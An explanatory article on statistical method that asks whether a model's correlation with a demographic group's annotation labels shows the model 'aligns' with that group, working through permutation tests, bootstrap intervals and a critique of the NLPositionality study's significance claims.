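# Does a correlation with a group's labels show that a model aligns with that group? What permutation tests can and cannot establish

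## Comparing a model's labels with a group's labels

Annotators label texts with judgments, such as whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's reply is unsafe. People once did nearly all of this work, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share. Because people disagree about what is offensive, researchers want to know whose judgments a model reproduces. They often average the labels that women, men, Black annotators or White annotators gave to a set of texts, then compute the correlation between each group's averages and the model's labels, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. Papers then report that a model "aligns" with one group or another. "Aligns" can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and a high correlation supports only the weakest of them.

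### Why people disagree, and why it matters whom a model follows

Agreement about offensive language is low even among people who know the subject. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement on a scale where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier studies that found an alpha of 0.5 for toxicity labels on Wikipedia discussion pages and 0.38 among researchers familiar with the definition of hate speech.

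Some of this disagreement is related to people's identities and beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did, and Black annotators found them more offensive than White annotators did. Both differences were about a third of a standard deviation. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). People with higher scores also tended to rate posts written in African American English more harshly, so differences in overall strictness can't fully explain the disagreement.

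Models do this work mainly because people are expensive. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fallback to Frontline* that recruiting annotators from every group of interest is slow and costly, and sometimes impossible for small groups. Social media companies also use models because they have so much content to review. Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that more advanced AI systems would take over more of its content enforcement and that it would rely less on outside vendors. In November, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees had complained that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. But where groups disagree, the number of mistakes depends on whose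 labels are treated as correct.

Model labels are also used to train and test other models, so a leaning in them can spread. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* that labels which reproduce one group's views over another's could further marginalise minorities. *Mod-Guide* (2026), which describes a moderation tool for speech about Indigenous and religious minorities, raises a similar concern about dominant cultural norms. The concern remains with newer models. When GPT-5.2 estimated offensiveness ratings in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), its accuracy varied most by age and was lowest for people aged 50 and over.

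### From labels to a correlation

Suppose a model and two groups of annotators, A and B, rate five posts from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive). The model gives each post one label. Each group has several annotators, so the researcher combines their labels for each post into a *group score*, usually the average. If three members of A label the third post 2, 3 and 4, A's score for that post is 3. Some researchers use the majority label instead.

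The researcher then computes *Pearson's r*, a number from −1 to 1. For each post, the researcher subtracts the model's average label from its label for that post, subtracts the average group score from the post's group score, and multiplies the two differences. The product is positive when the label and the score are both above or both below their averages. In this example, every average is 3.

| Post | Model | Group A | Group B | Product, model and A | Product, model and B |
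|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (−2) × (−2) = 4 | (−2) × (−1) = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | (−1) × (−2) = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sum | | | | 9 | 8 |

To get the correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1, we divide the sum by the square root of the product of two totals. One is the total of the squared distances of the model's labels from their average, and the other is the same total for the group's scores. This total is 10 for the model and for each group, so r is 9/10 = 0.9 for group A and 8/10 = 0.8 for group B. The *correlation gap*, the model's correlation with A minus its correlation with B, is 0.1.

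The correlation r does not depend on the level of the scores. A group whose average scores for the five posts were 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the model, even though the group gives the worst post only a middling score and the model gives it the highest label on the scale.

A group score is also an estimate. Amin and colleagues define a group's judgment of an item as the average over everyone in the group, but a dataset contains only a few of those people. Averaging helps a good deal. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens collected about nine labels per comment from annotators who agreed only weakly (an alpha of 0.29), yet the averages correlated at 0.67 with other people's scores for the same comments. With very few annotators, though, much of the noise remains. Amin and colleagues found that a GPT model's single estimate of how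 women would judge a comment was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

### The statistical terms

A correlation of 0.9 on only five posts could be luck. To judge that, a researcher starts from a *null hypothesis*, an exact statement to assume and then try to reject, such as "the model's labels have no relation to group A's scores". The *p-value* is how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would arise if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.03 means such a result would arise 3 times in 100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. One way to obtain a p-value is a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and recomputes the result each time.

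People often mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or wrongly take a small one to mean that the relation is strong. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote a guide to such errors, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A later review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found them widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

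A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. One such procedure is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws a sample of five posts at random from the original five, returning each post to the pool before drawing the next, so some posts may appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the correlation gap for that sample, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For example, in a sample containing post 1 once and posts 4 and 5 twice each, the model's correlation is 0.81 with group A and 0.86 with group B, which reverses the original order of the groups. If the interval for the gap includes zero, the data are not enough to tell which group is closer to the model.

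A bootstrap that resamples only posts shows how much the gap depends on the choice of posts. A researcher also has to resample annotators to learn how much the gap depends on who happened to be in each group.

Studies of this kind usually compare more than two groups, and each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons at the 0.05 level and no real difference exists in any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005 here. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Alipour and colleagues use, is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

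### Four claims that pass for one

"The model aligns with group A" can mean any of the following. Each claim includes the one before it and adds a condition.

1. The model's labels are related to A's.
2. They are related to A's more closely than to B's.
3. That difference recurs with other items, other annotators and other datasets.
4. Membership of A explains the difference, and not something that merely goes with membership.

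In the five-post example, the model's labels correlate at 0.9 with group A's and at 0.8 with group B's. If a high correlation were enough for alignment, the model would align with both groups, but a reader takes "aligns with A" to mean that the model is closer to A than to B. That is a claim about the difference between the two correlations. Testing each correlation separately against zero does not test that difference, even if one is significant and the other narrowly misses the threshold.

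The gap of 0.1 does exist in these five posts, but a small change in the labels would remove it. If B's annotators had scored the first two posts 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the model's correlation with B would also be 0.9. A larger dataset makes such accidents less likely, but even a narrow confidence interval describes only data like those the researcher sampled. Another dataset may have different kinds of posts, a different rating scale and annotators from a different recruiting site. Published findings do conflict. Alipour and colleagues note that two studies of the same dataset disagreed about whether models align with women.

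A difference that appears in every dataset may still have little to do with group membership. Suppose A's annotators always happen to receive posts that nearly everyone judges alike, while B's receive borderline ones. The model will correlate better with A every time, and swapping the posts would reverse the result. Post difficulty is then a *confounder*, something that differs between the groups and also affects agreement with the model. To show that membership itself explains the difference, a researcher would at least have to compare members of A and B who judged the same posts and are alike in whatever else affects agreement.

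Raters' beliefs also make it harder to tell whether group membership causes a difference in labels. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs shift ratings, and some beliefs are strongly associated with demographics. If a gap between two groups vanishes when a researcher compares people with the same attitudes, group membership may not have caused the gap, or it may have caused it by shaping those attitudes. The labels alone cannot show which explanation is right, and a paper that makes the strongest claim should state which explanation it adopts.

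### Agreement on the clear cases

The weakest claim, that a model's labels correlate positively with a group's labels, is true of almost any competent model and almost any group, because people agree about the clear items. Nearly everyone finds a friendly remark about the weather harmless and a violent threat offensive. If a model can tell these apart, its labels will correlate positively with the scores of women, men, Black annotators and White annotators.

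*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats one person's judgment of an item as the sum of a baseline (how people in general see the item), a shift that goes with the person's demographic profile, and a remainder peculiar to the person. In the three datasets it examines, no single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same item. Pairs of annotators agreed 63 to 71% of the time, and the rates for same-group and mixed pairs never differed by more than 3.1 percentage points.

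Averaging within a group cancels much of the personal remainder and leaves the baseline plus the group's shift. The baseline is common to every group, so a model that tracks it will correlate with all of them. In the study by Sap and colleagues, for example, Black annotators rated anti-Black posts more offensive than White annotators did, but both averages were high, at 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, randomly split 112 annotators of chatbot conversations into two halves and found that the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. This shows how stable the baseline becomes when enough people's ratings are averaged, though it doesn't measure agreement between groups, because each half contained a mixture of them.

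The common part can even hide outright disagreement. Suppose a model and a group label ten posts, and both give 1 to four harmless posts and 5 to four vile ones. On the two borderline posts, the model gives 2 and 4, while the group gives 4 and 2. The correlation across all ten posts is still 0.88.

Group differences are still real. When Wang and colleagues gave models the annotators' demographic profiles, predictions of individual labels barely improved, but predictions of group averages became measurably better, as one would expect if the shifts are small but systematic. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) showed that contested posts, where annotators often disagree, still help to train systems that detect offensive language, and that the labels on these posts are not random. But a dataset full of easy posts will give a high correlation with every group, whatever the model does with the contested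 ones.

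## How a permutation test works and what each kind of shuffle tests

In a permutation test, a researcher repeatedly shuffles the data in a way that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true, and recomputes the result each time. If few shuffles produce a result at least as strong as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real result. The meaning of a small p-value depends on what the researcher shuffled. In studies of annotators, this is usually either the labels or the annotators' demographic profiles, and the two shuffles can give very different impressions of the same data.

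### Origins

The statistician R. A. Fisher explained the logic in 1935 with an experiment on tea. A colleague claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cups had milk first, so someone who could taste no difference would have a 1/70 chance (about 0.014) of sorting them all correctly (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024, *Randomization Inference*).

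In the same year, Fisher applied the method to Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants, according to *A Chronicle of Permutation Statistical Methods* (Berry, 2014). E. J. G. Pitman then published three papers in 1937 and 1938 that worked out permutation tests for several kinds of data, including one for correlations. The arithmetic frustrated these early statisticians because the number of possible orders grows from 120 for five scores to more than 3.6 million for ten. T. Eden and F. Yates had already reduced the work in the early 1930s by using a random sample of the possible rearrangements, as computers do today.

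*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) argues that it is misleading to call Fisher's tea-tasting experiment a permutation test, because its logic depends on Fisher having physically randomised the cups. Researchers can't randomly assign an annotator's gender or race, so a permutation test on annotators needs some other justification.

### The procedure

1. Choose a statistic, such as a correlation or a correlation gap, before seeing the results.
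2. Compute it on the real data.
3. Shuffle the data and compute it again. Do this N times.
4. Count the shuffles that give a value at least as extreme as the real one. Call this number b.
5. The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true and shuffling doesn't change how probable the data are, then the real data and the N shuffled versions are N + 1 equally likely arrangements. The real result will therefore rank in the top 5% no more than 5% of the time. Statisticians call such a test exact. The argument works for any statistic and any sample size, and it doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve.

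The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements. This means the p-value can't be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. Many researchers instead report b/N, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this is wrong. With only 20 shuffles, a test that uses b/N and a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles the rate falls almost to 5%, but zeros remain a problem for anyone who runs many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero. The Bonferroni correction can't remove them, since zero is below every threshold. A researcher who compares many models with many groups faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

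When there are few possible arrangements, it is better to go through all of them. The p-value is then the share of arrangements, including the real one, that give a result at least as extreme as the observed result.

### Shuffling the labels

In the five-post example, the model labels the posts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Group A's scores are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, which have a correlation of 0.9 with the model's labels. Group B's scores are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, which have a correlation of 0.8. To test group A, we keep the model's labels fixed and assign A's five scores to the posts in each of the 120 possible orders.

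Five of the 120 orders give a correlation of at least 0.9. One is the perfect order, and the other four each swap one pair of neighbouring scores. A's real order is one of these four, with the 4 and the 5 swapped. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or 0.042.

Group B's correlation is 0.8. Three more orders reach it, each with two separate pairs of neighbours swapped, and B's real scores are in one of these three orders. That brings the total to eight, so the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067.

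At the usual threshold of 0.05, the correlation with A is significant and the correlation with B is not. This doesn't show that the model aligns with A but not with B, because no test has compared the two correlations. The difference in significance comes from three of the 120 orders. It also depends on counting only high correlations as extreme. If strongly negative correlations count too, both p-values double, to 0.083 and 0.133, and neither is significant.

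The null hypothesis of the *label shuffle* is that the model's labels have no relation to the group's scores. Rejecting it supports the weakest of the four alignment claims, that the two are related at all. This null is easy to reject in a dataset of realistic size. With 100 posts, a correlation of only 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.002, so a competent model will usually pass the test with every group.

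### Shuffling the annotators

To test whether a group differs from other annotators, a researcher has to shuffle which annotators belong to it. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues developed such a test in *GRASP* (2023) to check whether annotators from one demographic group agree with each other more than with outsiders. The test randomly reassigns the annotators' demographic profiles. A woman's profile may end up attached to a man's labels, but each person's labels stay together and on the same posts. Movva and colleagues later applied this *membership shuffle* to the correlation between a model and each group.

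Suppose three people in each group produced the scores in the five-post example:

| Annotator | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people count as group A. For every choice, we average the labels within the two new groups, correlate each group's averages with the model's labels, and take the difference between the two correlations.

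The real gap is 0.1, and two other assignments give a larger one. With A1, A3 and B1 as "group A", the correlations are 0.98 and 0.88, a gap of 0.11. With A2, A3 and B1, they are 0.99 and 0.85, a gap of 0.14. So three of the 20 assignments, including the real one, give a gap of at least 0.1 in A's favour, and the one-sided p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. Swapping the two group names in any assignment reverses the sign of the gap, so three more assignments give a gap of at least 0.1 in B's favour. The two-sided p-value is therefore 6/20, or 0.30, which means a gap of this size is not unusual when group names are assigned at random.

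Six people can be assigned to two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the smallest two-sided one is 2/20, or 0.10. Even if the groups disagreed about everything, a two-sided test could not reach significance at 0.05. Adding posts doesn't help, because the number of assignments depends only on the number of people in each group. With four people per group there are 70 assignments, as in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, and the smallest two-sided p-value falls to 2/70, or 0.029.

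A researcher can also test one group's correlation instead of the gap, by comparing it with the correlations of random sets of annotators of the same size. Here, A's correlation of 0.9 was significant in the label shuffle, but it ranks only 14th among the 20 possible trios. Trios that mix the two groups tend to have higher correlations because the groups' differences from the model partly cancel out when averaged.

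Group B's correlation of 0.8 is the lowest of the 20, so its one-sided p-value is 0.05, much smaller than the p-value for the gap. Because the choice of statistic can change the p-value this much, a researcher should choose the statistic in advance. Prabhakaran and colleagues calculate the p-value by dividing the number of strictly more extreme shuffles by N. No trio has a lower correlation than B, so their formula would give a p-value of exactly zero, even though there are only six people. The formula also counts only shuffles on the same side as the real result, so a researcher who has not picked a direction beforehand should double the p-value.

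The null hypothesis of the membership shuffle is that annotators' demographic profiles are unrelated to the labels they gave. Whether this is true doesn't depend on the model, which could correlate at 0.9 with every annotator or not at all with any of them. When the statistic is the correlation gap, the test bears on the second alignment claim, that the model is closer to A than to B. Because the test keeps the posts fixed, it can't show whether the gap would recur with other posts. The label shuffle keeps the annotators fixed, so it can't show whether its result would recur with other annotators.

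### When shuffling does make a difference

Both tests assume *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling doesn't change the probability of the data if the null hypothesis is true. The posts must be exchangeable for the label shuffle, and the annotators for the membership shuffle. If a dataset contains 50 near-copies of one insult, they carry little more information than a single copy, but the label shuffle treats them as 50 separate chances to agree.

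The condition fails badly if a researcher shuffles individual labels between groups when the labels are clustered by person. Suppose six annotators each judge 100 posts. Three are strict and give every post a 4, and three are lenient and give every post a 2. Group A happens to have two strict annotators and one lenient one, and group B has one strict and two lenient, so A's average is higher. If the researcher shuffles all 600 labels as though 600 people had given them, the p-value is less than one in a trillion. If the researcher shuffles the six people, half of the 20 possible assignments put at least two strict annotators in group A, so the p-value is 0.5.

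Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, found the same kind of discrepancy in a real trial. The trial removed weekend allied health services from six wards of a Melbourne hospital, one at a time in random order, to test whether patients then stayed longer. Only the order of the wards was random. When Zhang and Zhao shuffled that order, the simple difference in length of stay had a p-value of 0.083. When they instead shuffled which ward each patient had visited, the p-value was 0.0000 to four decimal places, because that shuffle treated patients as interchangeable between wards with different specialties. A statistic that allowed for differences between wards gave 0.004 with the correct shuffle, so the effect may well be real.

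Exchangeability also fails when groups judge different items. Suppose 20 annotators, ten from each group, each label one of two batches of posts. Eight members of A and two of B label the easy batch, and two members of A and eight of B label the borderline batch. Every annotator's labels correlate with the model's at 0.9 on the easy batch or 0.5 on the borderline one, regardless of group. The average correlation is then 0.82 for A and 0.58 for B. Shuffling group membership across all 20 annotators, ignoring batch, gives this gap a one-sided p-value of 0.012, even though group membership makes no difference to how anyone judges a post.

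The remedy is to shuffle profiles only among people who judged the same batch. Every such shuffle leaves eight members of A on the easy batch, so the gap is always 0.24 and the p-value is 1. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls these batches exchangeability blocks. Researchers can shuffle within blocks or move whole blocks, keeping the contents of each one together. The membership shuffle moves whole blocks, treating each annotator's labels as one block. According to *Multi-level block permutation*, restricting the shuffle this way controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on each other, but makes real differences harder to detect. At the extreme, if only A judged the easy batch and only B the borderline one, shuffling within batches would change nothing.

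A researcher can block only on differences that someone recorded. In an experiment, random assignment also protects against unrecorded ones. Zhang and Zhao propose the term "quasi-randomization test" for a test without that protection, even if the computation is the same. Every test that shuffles membership in demographic groups is a quasi-randomization test. If the women in a dataset are older than the men, or came from a different recruiting site, a small p-value may reflect age or recruitment, so the test can't establish the strongest claim, that group membership explains the difference. *Resampling-based methods for biologists* suggests that the bootstrap may suit observational data better than a permutation test, because the randomness in such data comes from sampling, not assignment.

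### No correlation is not the same as no relation

The label shuffle has another problem, even when posts are independent and everyone judges all of them. Its null hypothesis is that the model's labels and the group's scores are *independent*, meaning that one carries no information about the other. Researchers usually want to reject the hypothesis that the correlation is zero, but two sets of scores can have zero correlation and still be related.

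Suppose half the posts in a large dataset are bland, and both the model and the group always give them a 3. The other half are contentious, and the model and the group independently give each one a 1 or a 5. The true correlation is zero, because the model and the group agree about which posts are contentious but not about which of those are offensive. The scores are still related, since whenever the model gives a 3, the group does too.

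DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, worked out what happens to the test in such cases. Let x be the distance of the model's label from its average, and y the distance of the group's score from its average. When the true correlation is zero, the variance of the sample correlation from one large dataset to the next is proportional to

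τ² = mean of x²y² / (mean of x² × mean of y²).

Shuffling breaks the link between x and y, so the shuffled correlations vary as if τ² were 1. In the example, the means of x² and y² are both 2 and the mean of x²y² is 8, so τ² is 8/4 = 2. Real correlations therefore vary about 1.4 times as much as the shuffled ones, and a two-sided test at 0.05 rejects about 17% of the time. If only a tenth of the posts were contentious, τ² would be 10 and the test would reject more than half the time. The sample correlation would be positive in about half of those rejections, and a researcher would then probably report that the model aligns with the group.

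More data doesn't solve this. In one of DiCiccio and Romano's simulations, two uncorrelated quantities tended to take extreme values together. At a 5% threshold, the ordinary permutation test rejected in 10% of datasets with 10 pairs of values and in 29% of datasets with 200 pairs. The test can also reject too rarely. For another distribution, with τ² below 1, it rejected only 0.2% of the time at 200 pairs, so it would miss many real correlations.

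Their remedy is to *studentise* the correlation, which means dividing it by τ, an estimate of how much it varies. The researcher computes τ from the original data and again after every shuffle. For group A in the five-post example, the values of x²y² are 16, 1, 0, 4 and 4. Their mean is 5, so τ² is 5/(2 × 2) = 1.25. The studentised test is still exact if the scores are independent, and it is approximately right in large samples if they are only uncorrelated. In the simulation with 200 pairs, studentising reduced the false positives from 29% to 7%.

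Choosing between the ordinary and studentised tests can change the conclusion. For the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 Australian farms, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.039 and the studentised test gives 0.167. However, the studentised test may detect fewer real correlations. DiCiccio and Romano took 1,000 random samples of 30 people from a study of 462 in which blood pressure and obesity had a correlation of 0.23. The ordinary test rejected the null hypothesis in 279 samples and the studentised test in 221. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) addresses the same problem for Spearman's correlation, which uses the rank order of the scores and so suits ratings on a short scale.

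### What rejection and non-rejection mean

A small p-value is evidence that the null hypothesis is false in some respect, but not necessarily the one the researcher had in mind. The null hypothesis for the membership shuffle is that profiles are unrelated to labels, so the test can reject it because the groups differ in spread, even if their average views are the same. Ritzwoller and colleagues show this for a simpler statistic, the difference between two averages. When the averages are equal but the smaller group varies more, a permutation test rejects too often. They confirmed this with American earnings data, adjusted so that men and women had the same average log earnings but kept their different spreads. The ordinary test rejected too often, and studentising the statistic brought the error rate back to about 5%.

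Minority groups in annotation data are often small. If the members of a small group disagree widely, their average labels will be noisy and will tend to correlate less with any model's outputs. A researcher could easily mistake this lower correlation for a difference in what the group believes.

An exact null hypothesis is also easy to reject. The statistician John Tukey argued in 1991, in a passage that Ritzwoller and colleagues quote, that the effects of any two things always differ "in some decimal place", so it is more useful to ask whether the data reveal the direction of the difference. With enough annotators, a membership shuffle will detect a correlation gap too small to matter.

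A large p-value doesn't show that groups are equal. Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established" (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You*). With three annotators per group, the two-sided membership shuffle can't reach significance whatever the labels are, so a failure to reject isn't evidence about whether the groups differ. Larger datasets can have a milder form of the same problem. Movva and colleagues found no group whose correlation with GPT-4 fell outside the range for random groups of the same size, but they noted that this did not disprove meaningful differences. To argue that two groups are nearly equal, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the gap that excludes any difference large enough to matter.

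## NLPositionality: ranking groups by their correlation with a model

A common way to find out whom a model agrees with is to rank groups by their correlation with it. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) did this for 49 groups in *NLPositionality* and concluded that datasets and models align mainly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. They tested whether each group's correlation differed from zero, but not whether one group's correlation was higher than another's, which is what a ranking implies.

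*Positionality* is a social science term for the perspective people have because of their identity and experiences. Santy and colleagues apply it to software because developers' backgrounds affect which posts they collect, which languages the posts are in, and who labels them. A toxicity detector built around American English, for example, may miss "presstitute", an insult aimed at journalists in India.

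### How the study worked

Santy and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in online experiments to learn about themselves. Participants found out how often they agreed with an AI system and with people like them. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 labels on two tasks.

In the social acceptability task, 612 people rated actions such as "telling a woman what to do" on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The 300 actions came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgments about social norms. The researchers chose actions that the dataset's original annotators had marked as controversial, which left few easy cases to inflate the correlations.

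In the hate speech task, 484 people labelled posts as hate speech, not hate speech or "not sure". The 300 posts came from Dynahate, a dataset of posts that annotators wrote to be hard for software to classify. Half of the 300 were hateful, many only by implication.

Each participant judged about 25 actions or 15 posts. After each answer, they saw how the AI and other people from their country had responded, which may have influenced their later answers.

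NLPositionality averaged each group's labels for every item and computed Pearson's r between those averages and a dataset's or model's labels. For social acceptability, it used the original Social Chemistry labels, GPT-4 and Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments. For hate speech, it used the original Dynahate labels, GPT-4 and three specialised classifiers: Perspective API, Rewire API and HateRoBERTa. It then ranked the groups by r within eight categories, including age, education, gender and country of residence. It asked only people in the United States about ethnicity.

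### The evidence for a Western, White, educated and young lean

The study's main conclusion rests on these correlations:

| Labels from | English-speaking countries | College-educated | White | Aged 20–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social acceptability* | | | | |
| Social Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Delphi | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *Hate speech* | | | | |
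| Dynahate | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Perspective API | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Rewire API | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| HateRoBERTa | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The first column covers people whose country of longest residence was English-speaking. All 32 correlations are statistically significant, but whether a model leans toward a group depends on how that group's correlation compares with those of other groups.

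Some rankings are consistent. College-educated people came first or tied for first among education levels in all eight rows. Native English speakers ranked above non-native speakers in all eight, and nonbinary people ranked below both men and women. Perspective API's scores, for instance, correlated at 0.21 with nonbinary people's averages and at 0.34 with men's and women's. Black, Latino and Native American annotators usually ranked lowest among ethnic groups, though not for Perspective API.

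Agreement across the eight rows is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because every row within a task uses the same group averages. If nonbinary people's averages are noisy, the noise lowers their correlation with every model.

Other results don't fit the overall conclusion. On social acceptability, GPT-4's correlation was higher with residents of "Confucian" countries, such as China and Japan (0.77), than with residents of English-speaking ones (0.73). It was lower with PhD holders (0.61) than with people whose education ended at high school (0.64). Santy and colleagues also suggest that datasets align with their original annotators. Most of Social Chemistry's annotators were in their thirties, yet the dataset correlated less with people aged 30–40 (0.66) than with teenagers or people in their twenties.

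### What the significance marks test

An asterisk in the study's results marks a correlation with a p-value below 0.0000204, which is 0.001 with a Bonferroni correction for the 49 groups. The null hypothesis is that a group's correlation with the model is zero, so the test checks much the same thing as the label shuffle.

How small the p-value gets depends on the number of posts as well as on the correlation. A group with few annotators covers fewer posts, so it needs a higher correlation to earn an asterisk. The results for ethnic groups on hate speech show how much this matters:

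| Group | Labels given | r with Perspective API | p-value | r with GPT-4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,831 | 0.29 | 0.000015 | 0.38 | < 0.0000001 |
| Asian | 644 | 0.35 | 0.0000005 | 0.39 | < 0.0000001 |
| Black | 287 | 0.32 | 0.0010 | 0.37 | 0.000023 |
| Latino | 239 | 0.39 | 0.000024 | 0.31 | 0.0033 |
| Native American | 65 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Pacific Islander | 27 | 0.65 | 0.013 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

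White annotators have the lowest correlation with Perspective API of any group, but it is significant, while the higher correlation for Black annotators is not. Judging from the p-values, White annotators labeled all or nearly all of the 300 posts and Black annotators only about 170. If Black annotators had labeled all 300 with the same correlation of 0.32, their p-value would have been below 0.000001. Pacific Islanders have the highest correlation with both models, but neither correlation is marked as significant because they gave only 27 labels.

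The threshold is also stricter than it should be. A researcher can apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests or by dividing the threshold by that number. The study appears to do both. A correlation of 0.29 on 300 posts has a p-value of about 0.0000003, and multiplying that by 49 gives the 0.000015 reported for White annotators. The right threshold for these p-values would therefore be 0.001. With that threshold, GPT-4's correlation with Black annotators becomes significant, while Perspective API's remains non-significant, with a p-value of 0.00101. At least one asterisk is also wrong, since it marks Latino annotators' correlation with Perspective API as significant although the p-value is above the study's threshold.

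Very small groups can top a ranking by luck. Santy and colleagues report that GPT-4 aligns more strongly with residents of Baltic countries than with residents of English-speaking ones, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.42. The Baltic figure comes from 14 labels, which one or two people could have given. A 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.35 to 0.92, which includes 0.42. The interval accounts only for the choice of posts, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of volunteers.

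GPT-4's highest correlation on hate speech was with people aged 70–80, at 0.85, which doesn't fit well with a lean towards the young. But that figure comes from only 24 labels. To explain why small samples so often produce high correlations, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated quantities and looked at the correlations that passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. These false positives were roughly between 0.5 and 0.75 with 15 observations, and between 0.2 and 0.25 with 100.

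The number of labels also affects the correlations. White annotators gave about six labels per post, while Black annotators gave fewer than two for each post they covered, so noise probably lowers Black annotators' correlations more. In every category behind the study's main conclusion, the favoured group also gave the most labels. For example, people in their twenties gave more than any other age group, and college-educated people gave more than any other education group. Some of the apparent lean toward these groups could therefore come from who visited the website.

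### Why "significant" and "not significant" may not differ

The Perspective API results do not show that the tool aligns with White annotators but not with Black ones. Gelman and Stern (2006) warned against this kind of inference in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

Born (2019), in *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, applies their numerical example to two drugs meant to help sick mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds and drug B adds 10, each with a *standard error* of 10 seconds. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The p-values are 0.012 for A and 0.32 for B, so A appears to work and B does not appear to.

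The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The p-value is 0.29, so the data are quite compatible with two equally good drugs. When Born asks students whether A is significantly better, the vast majority vote yes.

One correlation can be significant and another non-significant even when the two estimates are close. Makin and Orban de Xivry show two groups of 20 people in which the relation between two measurements is almost identical, yet the correlation is significant in only one group. In the Perspective API results, the non-significant correlation is the higher of the two.

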